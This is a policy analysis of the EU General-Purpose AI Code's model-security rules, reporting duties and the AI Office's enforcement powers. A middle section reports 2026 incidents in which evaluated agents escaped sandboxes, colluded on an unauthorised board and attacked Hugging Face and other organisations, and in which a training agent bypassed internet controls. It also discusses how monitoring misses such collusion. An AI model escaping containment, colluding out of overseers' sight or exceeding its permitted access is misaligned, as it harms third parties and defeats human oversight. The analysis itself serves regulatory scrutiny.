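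On balance the minimum is too low for the companies at the frontier, but the text gives the AI Office a way to ask for more. Whether a threat is "expected" is a question of fact, and a developer of one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue in good faith that it does not expect a state to try to steal the model, particularly as its Security Goal must take account of what the model can do. The weakness is that a signatory that names an intelligence service in its Security Goal owes only "appropriate" mitigations, and neither the Code nor any guidance specifies how strong those must be.

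### How SL3 came and went

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have required signatories to meet at least "the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The final chapter differs from the draft on five points that matter for security.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | SL3 or equivalent | Non-state outsiders and insiders; no level named |
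| State attackers | SL4 or equivalent, if the signatory reasonably foresees attacks of that strength | Part of the goal if the signatory expects them; no level named |
| Listed measures | Illustrative examples | The default; a signatory that departs from one must achieve the same objective and justify the change |
| What is protected | Unreleased weights, plus training data, training code and algorithmic insights | The model, its weights and its physical infrastructure |
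| Models weaker than a downloadable one | No exemption | Exempt |

The March text would have required a company to reach SL3 but let it ignore any of the example measures if it got there another way. The July text gives the company more freedom over the result but requires it to account for each listed measure it replaces. The drafters also added measures that were not in the March list, such as integrity tests for staff and checks for tampering with training data.

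Removing the SL3 label weakened the requirement less than it might appear, because the glossary still describes the same attacker. The larger loss is a common published benchmark, which the AI Office could have used to hold every signatory to the same standard and compare their answers. Each company now writes its own description of the threat and its own argument that its security is sufficient. RAND warned in 2024 that without some shared calibration, different organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security needs.

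The drafters also dropped explicit protection for algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training work better or cost less. A rival who learns them can train a strong model without stealing anyone's weights. They are much harder to guard than a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. It lists 44 ways of stealing it. The difficulty of guarding these insights may explain the omission, although the general network measures in Appendix 4.1 will incidentally protect some of this material.

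The chairs gave reasons for adopting the SL3 goal, but not for removing it. In March they wrote that commenters had found the second draft's security measures too prescriptive, so they had set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it. They had also let companies put more effort into securing riskier versions of a model, such as later training snapshots, and had added models themselves to the list of insiders. Their statement on the final chapter mentions difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints" but doesn't connect either to security levels.

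Two explanations seem plausible, and the first is legal. Making SL3 compulsory would have tied a European compliance document to a report by RAND, a private American institute that could revise it at any time. RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and meant them to inform security teams rather than replace their judgement.

The other explanation is that companies were not ready. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that no company had stated its level publicly. If the guess was roughly right when the Code came into use, most signatories would have struggled to meet a compulsory SL3 from the first day, which is as much a reason to set a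 deadline as to remove the level.

SL3 reappeared in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code and was written by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The August 2025 version required a hypothetical developer to reach SL3 before developing a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. The indicator for this capability was solving, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR presented the framework as an illustration and warned that the measures it listed might not be enough for the risk.

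### Who had influence over the drafting

The AI Office's criteria for chairs and vice-chairs included having no financial interests in the field. According to the European Commission's third draft, an initial consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336. The chairs ran four working groups, met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament, and held separate workshops with the companies that would have to follow the rules.

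Those workshops prompted the main complaint about the process. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued that the large developers had a structural advantage because their staff could discuss the text directly with the people writing it, while most civil society groups were limited to crowded meetings and written comments. The complaint is especially strong for security, where the companies also know far more than anyone else about their systems.

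Providers' involvement in the drafting has a legal basis in Article 56, which lets the AI Office invite them to take part and gives everyone else a supporting role. The chairs openly listed the workshops with providers among the main features of the drafting, and they kept the final say over the text. Involving providers also had a practical purpose. Companies can decline to sign a voluntary code, so drafters who never spoke to them would have risked writing one that nobody adopted.

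Neither side can settle the argument by counting meetings, because what matters is whether the meetings changed the text. The evidence is clear on one subject, a commitment to check regularly that a company was following its own Framework. The chairs wrote in March that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had objected to the paperwork this involved, and they then removed the check. They attributed their changes on security only to "feedback", without saying whose.

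HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for clients, also had a stake and commented on the drafts. Booth and Woolslayer (2025), in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, say that the company pressed for proven security practices such as red-teaming. Appendix 4.5 includes red-teaming and bug bounties, but both were already in the March draft and are standard practices that the chairs could easily have included without prompting.

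The most important change, from SL3 to a goal that each company sets, is also the least documented. In March the chairs ended each commitment with a summary of what they had changed and why, but the final chapter has none. The chairs had announced that in the last round they would again draw on the survey, the working groups and the provider workshops. The companies therefore had an opportunity to press for the change, but this doesn't prove that they did. The additions to the final text, including the duty to justify each substitute measure, also fit poorly with the idea that industry simply got what it wanted. A short note from the chairs explaining why they removed SL3 would have dealt with most of the suspicion about industry influence.

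### What happened to the sandboxes in summer 2026

Two cases from the summer of 2026 test the sandboxes and monitoring in Appendix 4. OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, reported that their models had escaped the environments meant to contain them and attacked other organisations.

The larger case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Attackers broke into it between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably a swarm of its own agents, models that act on their own over many steps. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI published its findings the following month in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

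METR's separate *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation was scored, and METR did not think they were chiefly after the answers.

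On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 produced ran on 15 systems.

Both cases bear on the objective in Appendix 4.4 of reducing the risk of self-exfiltration, for which the listed measure is sandboxing. Neither case's published findings centred on a model stealing its own weights, which is the event the objective describes. But a model that can get from a test environment to another company's servers has already completed one part of an escape. To take its weights, it would still have to read them and send out a very large file, which the encryption, access controls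 and output limits in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 make harder. The incidents are evidence about the sandboxes but provide little evidence about those other barriers.

Anthropic's misconfiguration also concerns an objective in Appendix 4.5, to validate access controls and find security gaps. The listed measure is frequent red-teaming, "as appropriate". A red-teamer who started inside the test environment and tried to get out might well have found the open route before the models did. The appendix does not specify that companies should test their sandboxes from the inside, although the threat of self-exfiltration comes from there.

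The OpenAI case is more troubling for the two objectives in Appendix 4.5 on detecting malicious activity and responding to it in time. OpenAI discovered who was behind the attack a week after it ended, and by then the victim had already gone public. The listed measures are monitoring software on all networks and devices and a team to answer its alerts. Such software looks for signs of an intruder, but agents in a hacking test constantly produce those signs because hacking is their task. A company could adopt every listed measure without anyone reading the messages its agents send each other. The drafters named collusion between models in Appendix 1 as a possible source of systemic risk, but they included no measure aimed at it in Appendix 4.

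Fixing the test environments did not end the problem. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a control on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models could use tools. This case again concerns the sandboxing objective, but it happened during training, where Commitment 6 also applies.

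A higher RAND level would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face. The chapter addresses harm that a model does to somebody else's systems mainly through its rules on risk assessment, safety mitigations and incident reporting, not through Commitment 6. There is good reason to treat stronger sandboxes as a precaution against such harm as well as against self-copying.

The attack is relevant to the Security Goal in another way, because the Code defines outside attackers by their headcount, time and budget, as RAND did in 2024. Seven hundred agents can't do as much as seven hundred professionals, but a small criminal group that can run capable models can do far more work than its headcount suggests, and a million euros will buy more of that work as models improve. RAND cautioned that its estimates of what each kind of attacker can do described the present and could change substantially.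 A Security Goal that still assumes ten people doing the work themselves now needs a good justification.

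## How does the AI Office learn whether a signatory keeps its word?

A signatory could set a demanding Security Goal and neglect it for a year without its chatbot's users noticing. The AI Office learns about a company's security mostly from the company itself, which sends it a Framework, a Model Report for each model, and a further report after a serious incident. The Office can also learn from informal talks, whistleblowers, business customers and, as the Commission has admitted, journalists.

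### The documents a signatory sends

A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk. A signatory must then approve its Framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before launch. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, it gives the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it. It does the same for every update, and explains what changed and why.

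The Framework describes security only in general terms. The details go in the Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the signatory describes its Security Goal, every security mitigation it has implemented, and how these meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's report. The signatory also justifies any substitute for a measure in Appendix 4 and outlines the new security mitigations it plans for its next models. The AI Office can ask about these plans later.

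If an outside firm has reviewed a signatory's security, the signatory includes the firm's report, provided that existing confidentiality agreements allow it and the reviewer keeps control over publication. A signatory that hired its reviewers under a strict confidentiality clause could therefore withhold a damning review from the AI Office.

Signatories update a Model Report when they have reason to think its argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. For their most capable models, they also send an update at least every six months. They can skip this regular update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if they will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. These exceptions depend on the models, not on how well the company protects them. A company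 that moved its weights to a new cloud provider without changing the model would have to send an update only if the move undermined the report's argument about risk.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What the signatory may black out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of approval | Nothing |
| Model Report | By launch; updates within five business days of approval | Whatever a national security law requires it to withhold |
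| First incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved | Whatever other EU law requires it to withhold |

The exception for national security covers any country's law that binds the signatory, so an American or Chinese statute could limit what the AI Office can read. A company may redact a passage only if the law requires it, not merely because its government would prefer it. But the AI Office would struggle to check this without seeing the passage. Such redactions are most likely in the security part, because a company that plans for foreign spies may be relying on classified warnings from its own government.

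A signatory may also send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report at once. The interim report has to cover the company's reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in systemic risk, but it need not include the security part. So the AI Office might not know what protects the model's weights for up to three weeks after a launch.

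### How much can it check?

When signatories test a model for dangerous capabilities, they send the AI Office their conclusions and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if it asks. They use independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. If they use none, they explain why.

The rules on security are much looser. Signatories describe their mitigations but do not promise to attach logs, red-team findings or test results. They need an outside review only where their internal expertise is inadequate, and those that go without one need not explain why. For safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, signatories also have to describe the limitations. The Code has no such requirement for security, so a Model Report could describe every security mitigation without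 mentioning that one of them works poorly.

The risk of leaks is a reasonable concern, but it justifies handling security information carefully rather than asking for less of it. A file describing the weaknesses of every leading AI developer would be valuable to an intelligence service, and the AI Office would have to guard it. The chapter already lets the AI Office specify a secure channel for Model Reports, and officials could also read the most sensitive material at the company's premises without taking copies.

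The AI Office can ask for more than the Model Report, because the records that signatories keep of their decisions on risk also cover security. The report's written description is still useful, because it puts the company's claims on record. If someone stole weights from a disk that the report described as encrypted, the AI Office could compare that description with the facts, though only after the theft.

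Lapses that cause no harm are harder to find. The final chapter includes a check on whether a company follows its own Framework, although the chairs had cut such a check from the March draft. At least once every 12 months after a launch, the signatory assesses its Framework, lists the occasions on which it failed to follow it and, where there is a risk of further failures, writes a plan to prevent them. This assessment would be the most direct evidence of whether a signatory keeps its word, but signatories do not promise to send it to the AI Office. If a company found that it had left a backup unencrypted for three months and that nobody had touched it, it would record the lapse. Unless the lapse undermined its Model Report or led it to change the Framework, the AI Office would learn of it only by asking.

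The AI Office also needs staff to read what signatories send. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 people there worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began. The office can also draw on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At the end of July 2026 the Commission announced 38 additional staff, according to *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, an Associated Press report carried by Financial Express. That is probably enough people to read the reports of a dozen or so companies, but judging a claim about confidential computing takes a specialist, and the totals do not show how many such specialists the office has.

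### Reporting a breach

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and signatories accept fixed deadlines under Commitment 9. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. The period starts when the company becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The five-day rule expressly covers the exfiltration of model weights. The glossary defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an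 unauthorised person or by the model itself, so a signatory would have to report an intruder who opened the file but failed to copy it.

Suppose a signatory loses a set of weights in the spring of 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Monitoring software flags odd traffic from a storage server; the security team blames a faulty backup |
| 4 March | Engineers discover that an outsider used a contractor's account to copy the weights and obtain the key |
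| 9 March | Deadline for the initial report |
| 6 April | Deadline for the first four-weekly update |
| 4 May | Deadline for the second update |
| 20 May | The company has replaced its keys, closed the route and reassessed the risks, and treats the incident as resolved |
| 19 July | Deadline for the final report, 60 days after resolution |

In the initial report the company gives the approximate dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence it has. It also describes its response, recommends any action the authorities should take, and notes what it does not yet know. The company can leave the root cause analysis for the final report, 140 days after the first alert in this example, but should include what it learns in the updates before then. It also has to update its Model Report, because the theft undermines the case that its security was good enough.

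If the team had understood the alert on 1 March, the first report would have been due on 6 March, three days earlier. A company with poor monitoring may therefore report late without breaking any deadline. In the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI's five days to report the attack on Hugging Face would have run from 20 July, when it traced the attack to its own agents. Whether Anthropic was late depends on when it noticed that its models had broken into other organisations.

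Under the glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the remaining risk. The company in the example meets this test on 20 May, although the thief still has the weights. If the thief then used the model to help wreck a waterworks' control equipment, the company would have two days to report after learning of its model's part in the attack, but it might never find out, because it cannot monitor a stolen copy.

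The Commission published a form for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal notes that the form has no field for saying whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm also doubts whether the assurance that reporting is no admission of wrongdoing will hold in practice. Companies will watch what happens to the first few that report promptly.

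The legal duty behind these deadlines may be narrower than the promise. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches are not listed, so a provider that had not signed could argue that copying a file damages nobody's property and need not be reported. A signatory would find this harder to argue, because Measure 9.3 names exfiltration. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but might not cover future incidents. Any standard that replaces the Code should close this gap first.

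### Talks, whistleblowers and customers

From August 2025 the AI Office also held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers discussed how they assess and reduce systemic risk. The dialogues ran through the grace period, and the Commission said it would continue them after August 2026, "if anything" more intensively.

Companies have a reason to take part in dialogue with the Commission, because it can spare them a formal request for information. When the AI Office sent its first requests, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said some developers had not received one because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* records that requests went to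 more than 30 companies that had stayed out of the dialogues and had not published summaries of their training data. This matches Ayres and Braithwaite's description of how the bottom of their pyramid works.

In a dialogue, though, the company decides what to show. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's incidents and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. She had not verified the report.

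Insiders can contradict a company's account through the Commission's whistleblower tool, which is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, they can write in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there without giving their names. This is important because EU rules against retaliation probably give little protection to an engineer employed in San Francisco. But anonymity is least reliable for security, where perhaps a dozen people know that a particular control is missing and the company can guess who reported it.

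Reports from employees may be the AI Office's most valuable source of information about security, because a missing control doesn't show up in a model's answers and the people who know about it work for the signatory.

Downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model, can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) if they suspect that the model's developer has broken its duties, including the one on cybersecurity. They must show that they qualify, set out a reasoned case and sign it. Most reach the model over the internet and see only its answers, so they are better placed to complain about missing documentation than about unencrypted weights. They may also hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

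The Commission's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers. If a runaway model attacks a company that does not build on it, the company therefore has no formal way to complain that the developer breached Article 55. It can still report the incident, and signatories promise to tell outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or the AI Office.

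### What the public sees

Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report describes the risk assessment and the safety and security mitigations in broad terms. The company may remove anything whose publication would weaken its protections or reveal commercial secrets. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

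The full documents stay with the AI Office, which must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Signatories do not promise to publish their incident reports either, so the public learns of a breach only if the company or a victim discloses it, or if someone leaks it.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of the measures a company has substituted for those in Appendix 4 would help attackers. The case for hiding the Security Goal is weaker. If a company disclosed that it plans to defend against criminal gangs but not intelligence services, those services would learn little that they could not find out by trying, while customers and legislators would learn a great deal. A clear public summary would also give whistleblowers, who may never have seen the Model Report, something to compare with what they see at work.

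### Learning from the press

At the end of July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies' incident reports gave the Commission no overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press, according to the Portuguese news site ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that other companies had also had incidents, and that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions.

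The two accounts are compatible, because the cases that reached Brussels through the press need not be the ones the companies reported in July. The November admission also does not prove that a signatory broke its promise. A newspaper may have published the story before the five days were up, or the company may not have noticed the incident or may have judged it too minor to count.

Virkkunen's reply that reports did arrive is a fair defence of the companies, but it points to a fault in the design. Under Commitment 9, each company files a separate report for each of its serious incidents. Signatories do not have to send a running total or say how many of their incidents took place in Europe, which was one of the things she wanted to know. No measure requires a report on a near miss alone, meaning an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories do take near misses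 into account when they identify systemic risks, and one can be a reason to reassess a Framework or update a Model Report. Near misses also belong in the report on a serious incident if they seem connected to it. The agent that got past OpenAI's internet controls in September and queried an outside chatbot would probably count as a near miss. A regulator trying to judge whether sandboxes are getting worse would want to hear of every such case.

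The AI Office has begun to gather information on incidents itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office presented a survey of technological developments, including incidents, at a meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. A short quarterly return from each signatory, listing serious incidents and near misses, would give the Office better information. It would also show which companies never report a near miss. A developer that runs thousands of agents and reports no near misses is probably not looking for them.

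## What can the AI Office do to a provider that falls short?

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from a provider, examine its model, require changes, take the model off the European market and fine the company. The Act gives some of these powers to the Office and others to the Commission, but the Office is part of the Commission, so the difference is mostly wording. The powers apply to both signatories and non-signatories because the Office enforces the Act, not the Code.

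The AI Office is well equipped to question companies about their security and to punish them, but the wording of Article 93 makes it harder for the Office to make a company fix a particular weakness.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What the provider must do | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | At any time | Nothing | None |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | When the panel suspects a concrete EU-wide risk | Nothing, until the Commission uses another power | None |
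| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Answer correctly, completely and on time | Fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Give access to the model | Fine |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | Before it requests information, access or measures | Nothing | None |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | When an evaluation raises serious concern | Carry them out | Fine |
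| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Limit or end the model's availability | Fine |

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps all the fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Monitoring and alerts

*Article 89* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to "approved" codes of practice. The word "approved" is out of date because the 2026 amendment abolished the approval step without changing Article 89. This probably matters little, since the Office may monitor compliance with Article 55 whatever the Code's status. Monitoring includes reading Frameworks and Model Reports.

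An alert comes from outside the Office, from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who advise on the risks of general-purpose models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). A simple majority of the members, 31 of the 60, must support it (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). It must give the facts and its reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may then use its other powers, but it does not have to.

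The panel is poorly placed to warn about weak security. Its members can test a public model and find that it helps with hacking, but they can't learn from such tests how well the provider protects it. They can ask the Commission to request information from the provider if they need it for their work, but they would usually need a hint from an insider or a published incident to know what to ask for.

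### Must a provider answer a request for information?

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. It can therefore ask for material that signatories do not routinely send, such as the registry of devices that hold model weights, red-team findings, or the yearly assessment of how well the provider followed its own Framework.

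Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. The provider's lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

Article 91 has no voluntary version, but the 2026 amendment has made this duty easy to misread by introducing "simple requests". *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Office seek information by simple request or by formal decision. A company must reply to a decision but may ignore a simple request, though any answer it gives must be truthful. Article 75a applies to certain AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot, and not to the models inside them. Mondaq draws the same line between systems and models. Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen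 told the European Parliament that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026, as Agence Europe reported.

A model provider must therefore answer. But one company can receive both kinds of request. OpenAI could decline a simple request about ChatGPT as a product, but it would have to answer an Article 91 request about how it protects the model behind ChatGPT. The Office has to state the legal basis in either case, so the company can tell which rule applies.

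Commentators also differ on the maximum fine for a provider that ignores a request or denies access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101, however, lists both failures alongside breaches of the Act itself, under a single ceiling of 3% or €15 million. The lower figures match the fines that Mondaq describes for misleading information about AI systems.

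### Access to the model and its infrastructure

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The first ground applies to all of a provider's duties under the Act, including security, so an evaluation can cover more than what the model can do.

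*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for model providers, details the access that the European Commission can request. The Commission may ask for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and its evaluators may receive every level of access that the company's own employees have. The decision requesting access sets a deadline, and the provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

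Access to infrastructure is the most useful part for security, because an expert could use it to check whether the stored weights are encrypted, which accounts can read them, and whether copying them sets off an alarm. Background checks, staff training and the locks on a data centre are harder to examine this way. The regulation does not mention entering buildings, so for these the Office would have to rely on documents and answers to its questions.

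Evaluators with this much access are themselves a security risk. The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This makes sense for tests of a model's behaviour, because a company that could watch the tests could prepare for the next round. But companies also use logs to detect theft, and an attacker who took over an evaluator's account would be harder to detect without them. Careful evaluators would switch off only the logs that reveal their tests and keep the logs on the weights running. The regulation provides some protection by requiring the Commission to assess experts' information security before appointing them.

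Such experts may be hard to find because the firms that know most about protecting model weights are likely to have worked for the companies that own them. When judging experts' independence, the Commission must take into account their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule does not automatically exclude these firms, but a provider can submit objections to an appointment.

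### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from a provider. The request amounts to an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The simplest order the Commission can give, to take appropriate measures to comply, covers only the obligations in Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. The security duty is in Article 55, so the Commission cannot use this power to require a provider to bring its security up to the legal standard.

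The AI Office can order mitigation measures only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". If the Office learned that a provider kept old training snapshots on an unencrypted disk, it could not immediately order the company to encrypt them. It would first need grounds for an evaluation, and would then have to consult the Board, carry out the evaluation and establish that the weakness creates a risk on a European scale. It would have a good case if the snapshots came from one of the world's most capable models, but if the model were only slightly better than those anyone can download, the company could argue that a theft would change very little.

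The Commission may also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, on the sole condition that the measure is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act allows the Commission to take a model off the market over its security without an evaluation, but requires one before the Commission can order a provider to encrypt a disk. In practice, the principle of proportionality, which requires EU authorities to choose the mildest measure that works, would usually rule out a withdrawal in such a case. The legislators probably meant mitigation measures to cover all the duties on systemic risk and did not consider security lapses that a company could fix in a week.

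The procedural regulation lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach, and it may keep a model off the market in the meantime. A provider might challenge this power in court, because Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a ban on selling a model is arguably more than either.

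### Commitments instead of orders

The Office may invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, access or measures. This is a formal step, separate from the technical compliance dialogues. The Act does not require a provider to take part, but a provider that declines loses a chance to settle the matter.

During a dialogue about measures, a provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

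Commitments may be the Office's most useful power for security. They avoid the awkward wording on orders, and they can be much more specific than the Code. A provider could promise, for example, that by a certain date it will run its most capable model only on hardware with confidential computing. It could even commit to RAND's SL3, which the drafters removed from the Code. The Office could then check one company against a fixed standard without rewriting the rules for everyone.

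The penalty for breaking such a commitment is less clear than it should be. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a provider could argue that it offered the commitment and the Commission never requested it. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to reopen a case when a provider breaks its commitments. The Commission could then fine the provider for the underlying breach of Article 55, but it would have to prove that breach first.

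### The provider's rights and the time limits

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies already have under the EU's market surveillance rules. The authority must give reasons for its decision and normally hear the provider first. To impose a fine, the Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and give it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, that provider may comment before the Commission closes it without a fine.

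The company also has a right to receive the documents that the Commission cites in its findings, with business secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted file, and they may not pass its contents on to their client. This is sensible in a security case, where the file could contain another company's network plans. The Commission may require the advisers to read some or all of the documents at its premises.

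The provider can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the conduct ends. If a provider left a model's weights unencrypted until 1 June 2028, the Commission could impose a fine until 1 June 2033. If the Commission requested information about the lapse on 1 June 2031, the five years would start again and run until 1 June 2036. Further steps could extend the period, but not beyond 1 June 2038, ten years after the lapse ended, unless a court case had suspended it. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

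These rules for models came into force on 10 August 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate draft for AI systems, which the Commission published on 12 October. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart a five-year period, again with a cap of ten years, and operators would have access to the file only through outside advisers. The Commission accepted comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules in the last quarter of 2026.

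### Stronger powers over chatbots than over models

The 2026 amendment left Articles 89 to 94 unchanged but made the Office the supervisor of many AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Office gained the power to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalty payments, which are fines that grow until the company complies. The regulation limits both powers to AI systems.

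| | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under the Office's supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Always binding | Binding only when made by decision |
| Visits to company premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Orders to comply | Articles 53 and 54 only | Any relevant provision of the Act |
| Daily penalties | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Breach of a binding commitment | Commission may reopen the case | Fine |
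| Recovery of enforcement costs | No express power | Yes |

The Office therefore has stronger powers over a chatbot than over the model behind it, although stealing the model does far more damage than copying the chatbot's interface. Article 101 explains how to set "the fine or periodic penalty payment" but gives the Commission no power to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers, so the wording may be left over from an earlier plan.

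The Office might learn something about a model's security while inspecting a product that uses it. It may use what it learns for any purpose under the Act, including enforcement of Article 55. But it must inspect for a reason connected with the product, and it may enter only premises in the EU. Many of the data centres that hold model weights are elsewhere.

### When does a fine pay for better security?

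The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Legal 500 describes a rule under which smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 does not include it.

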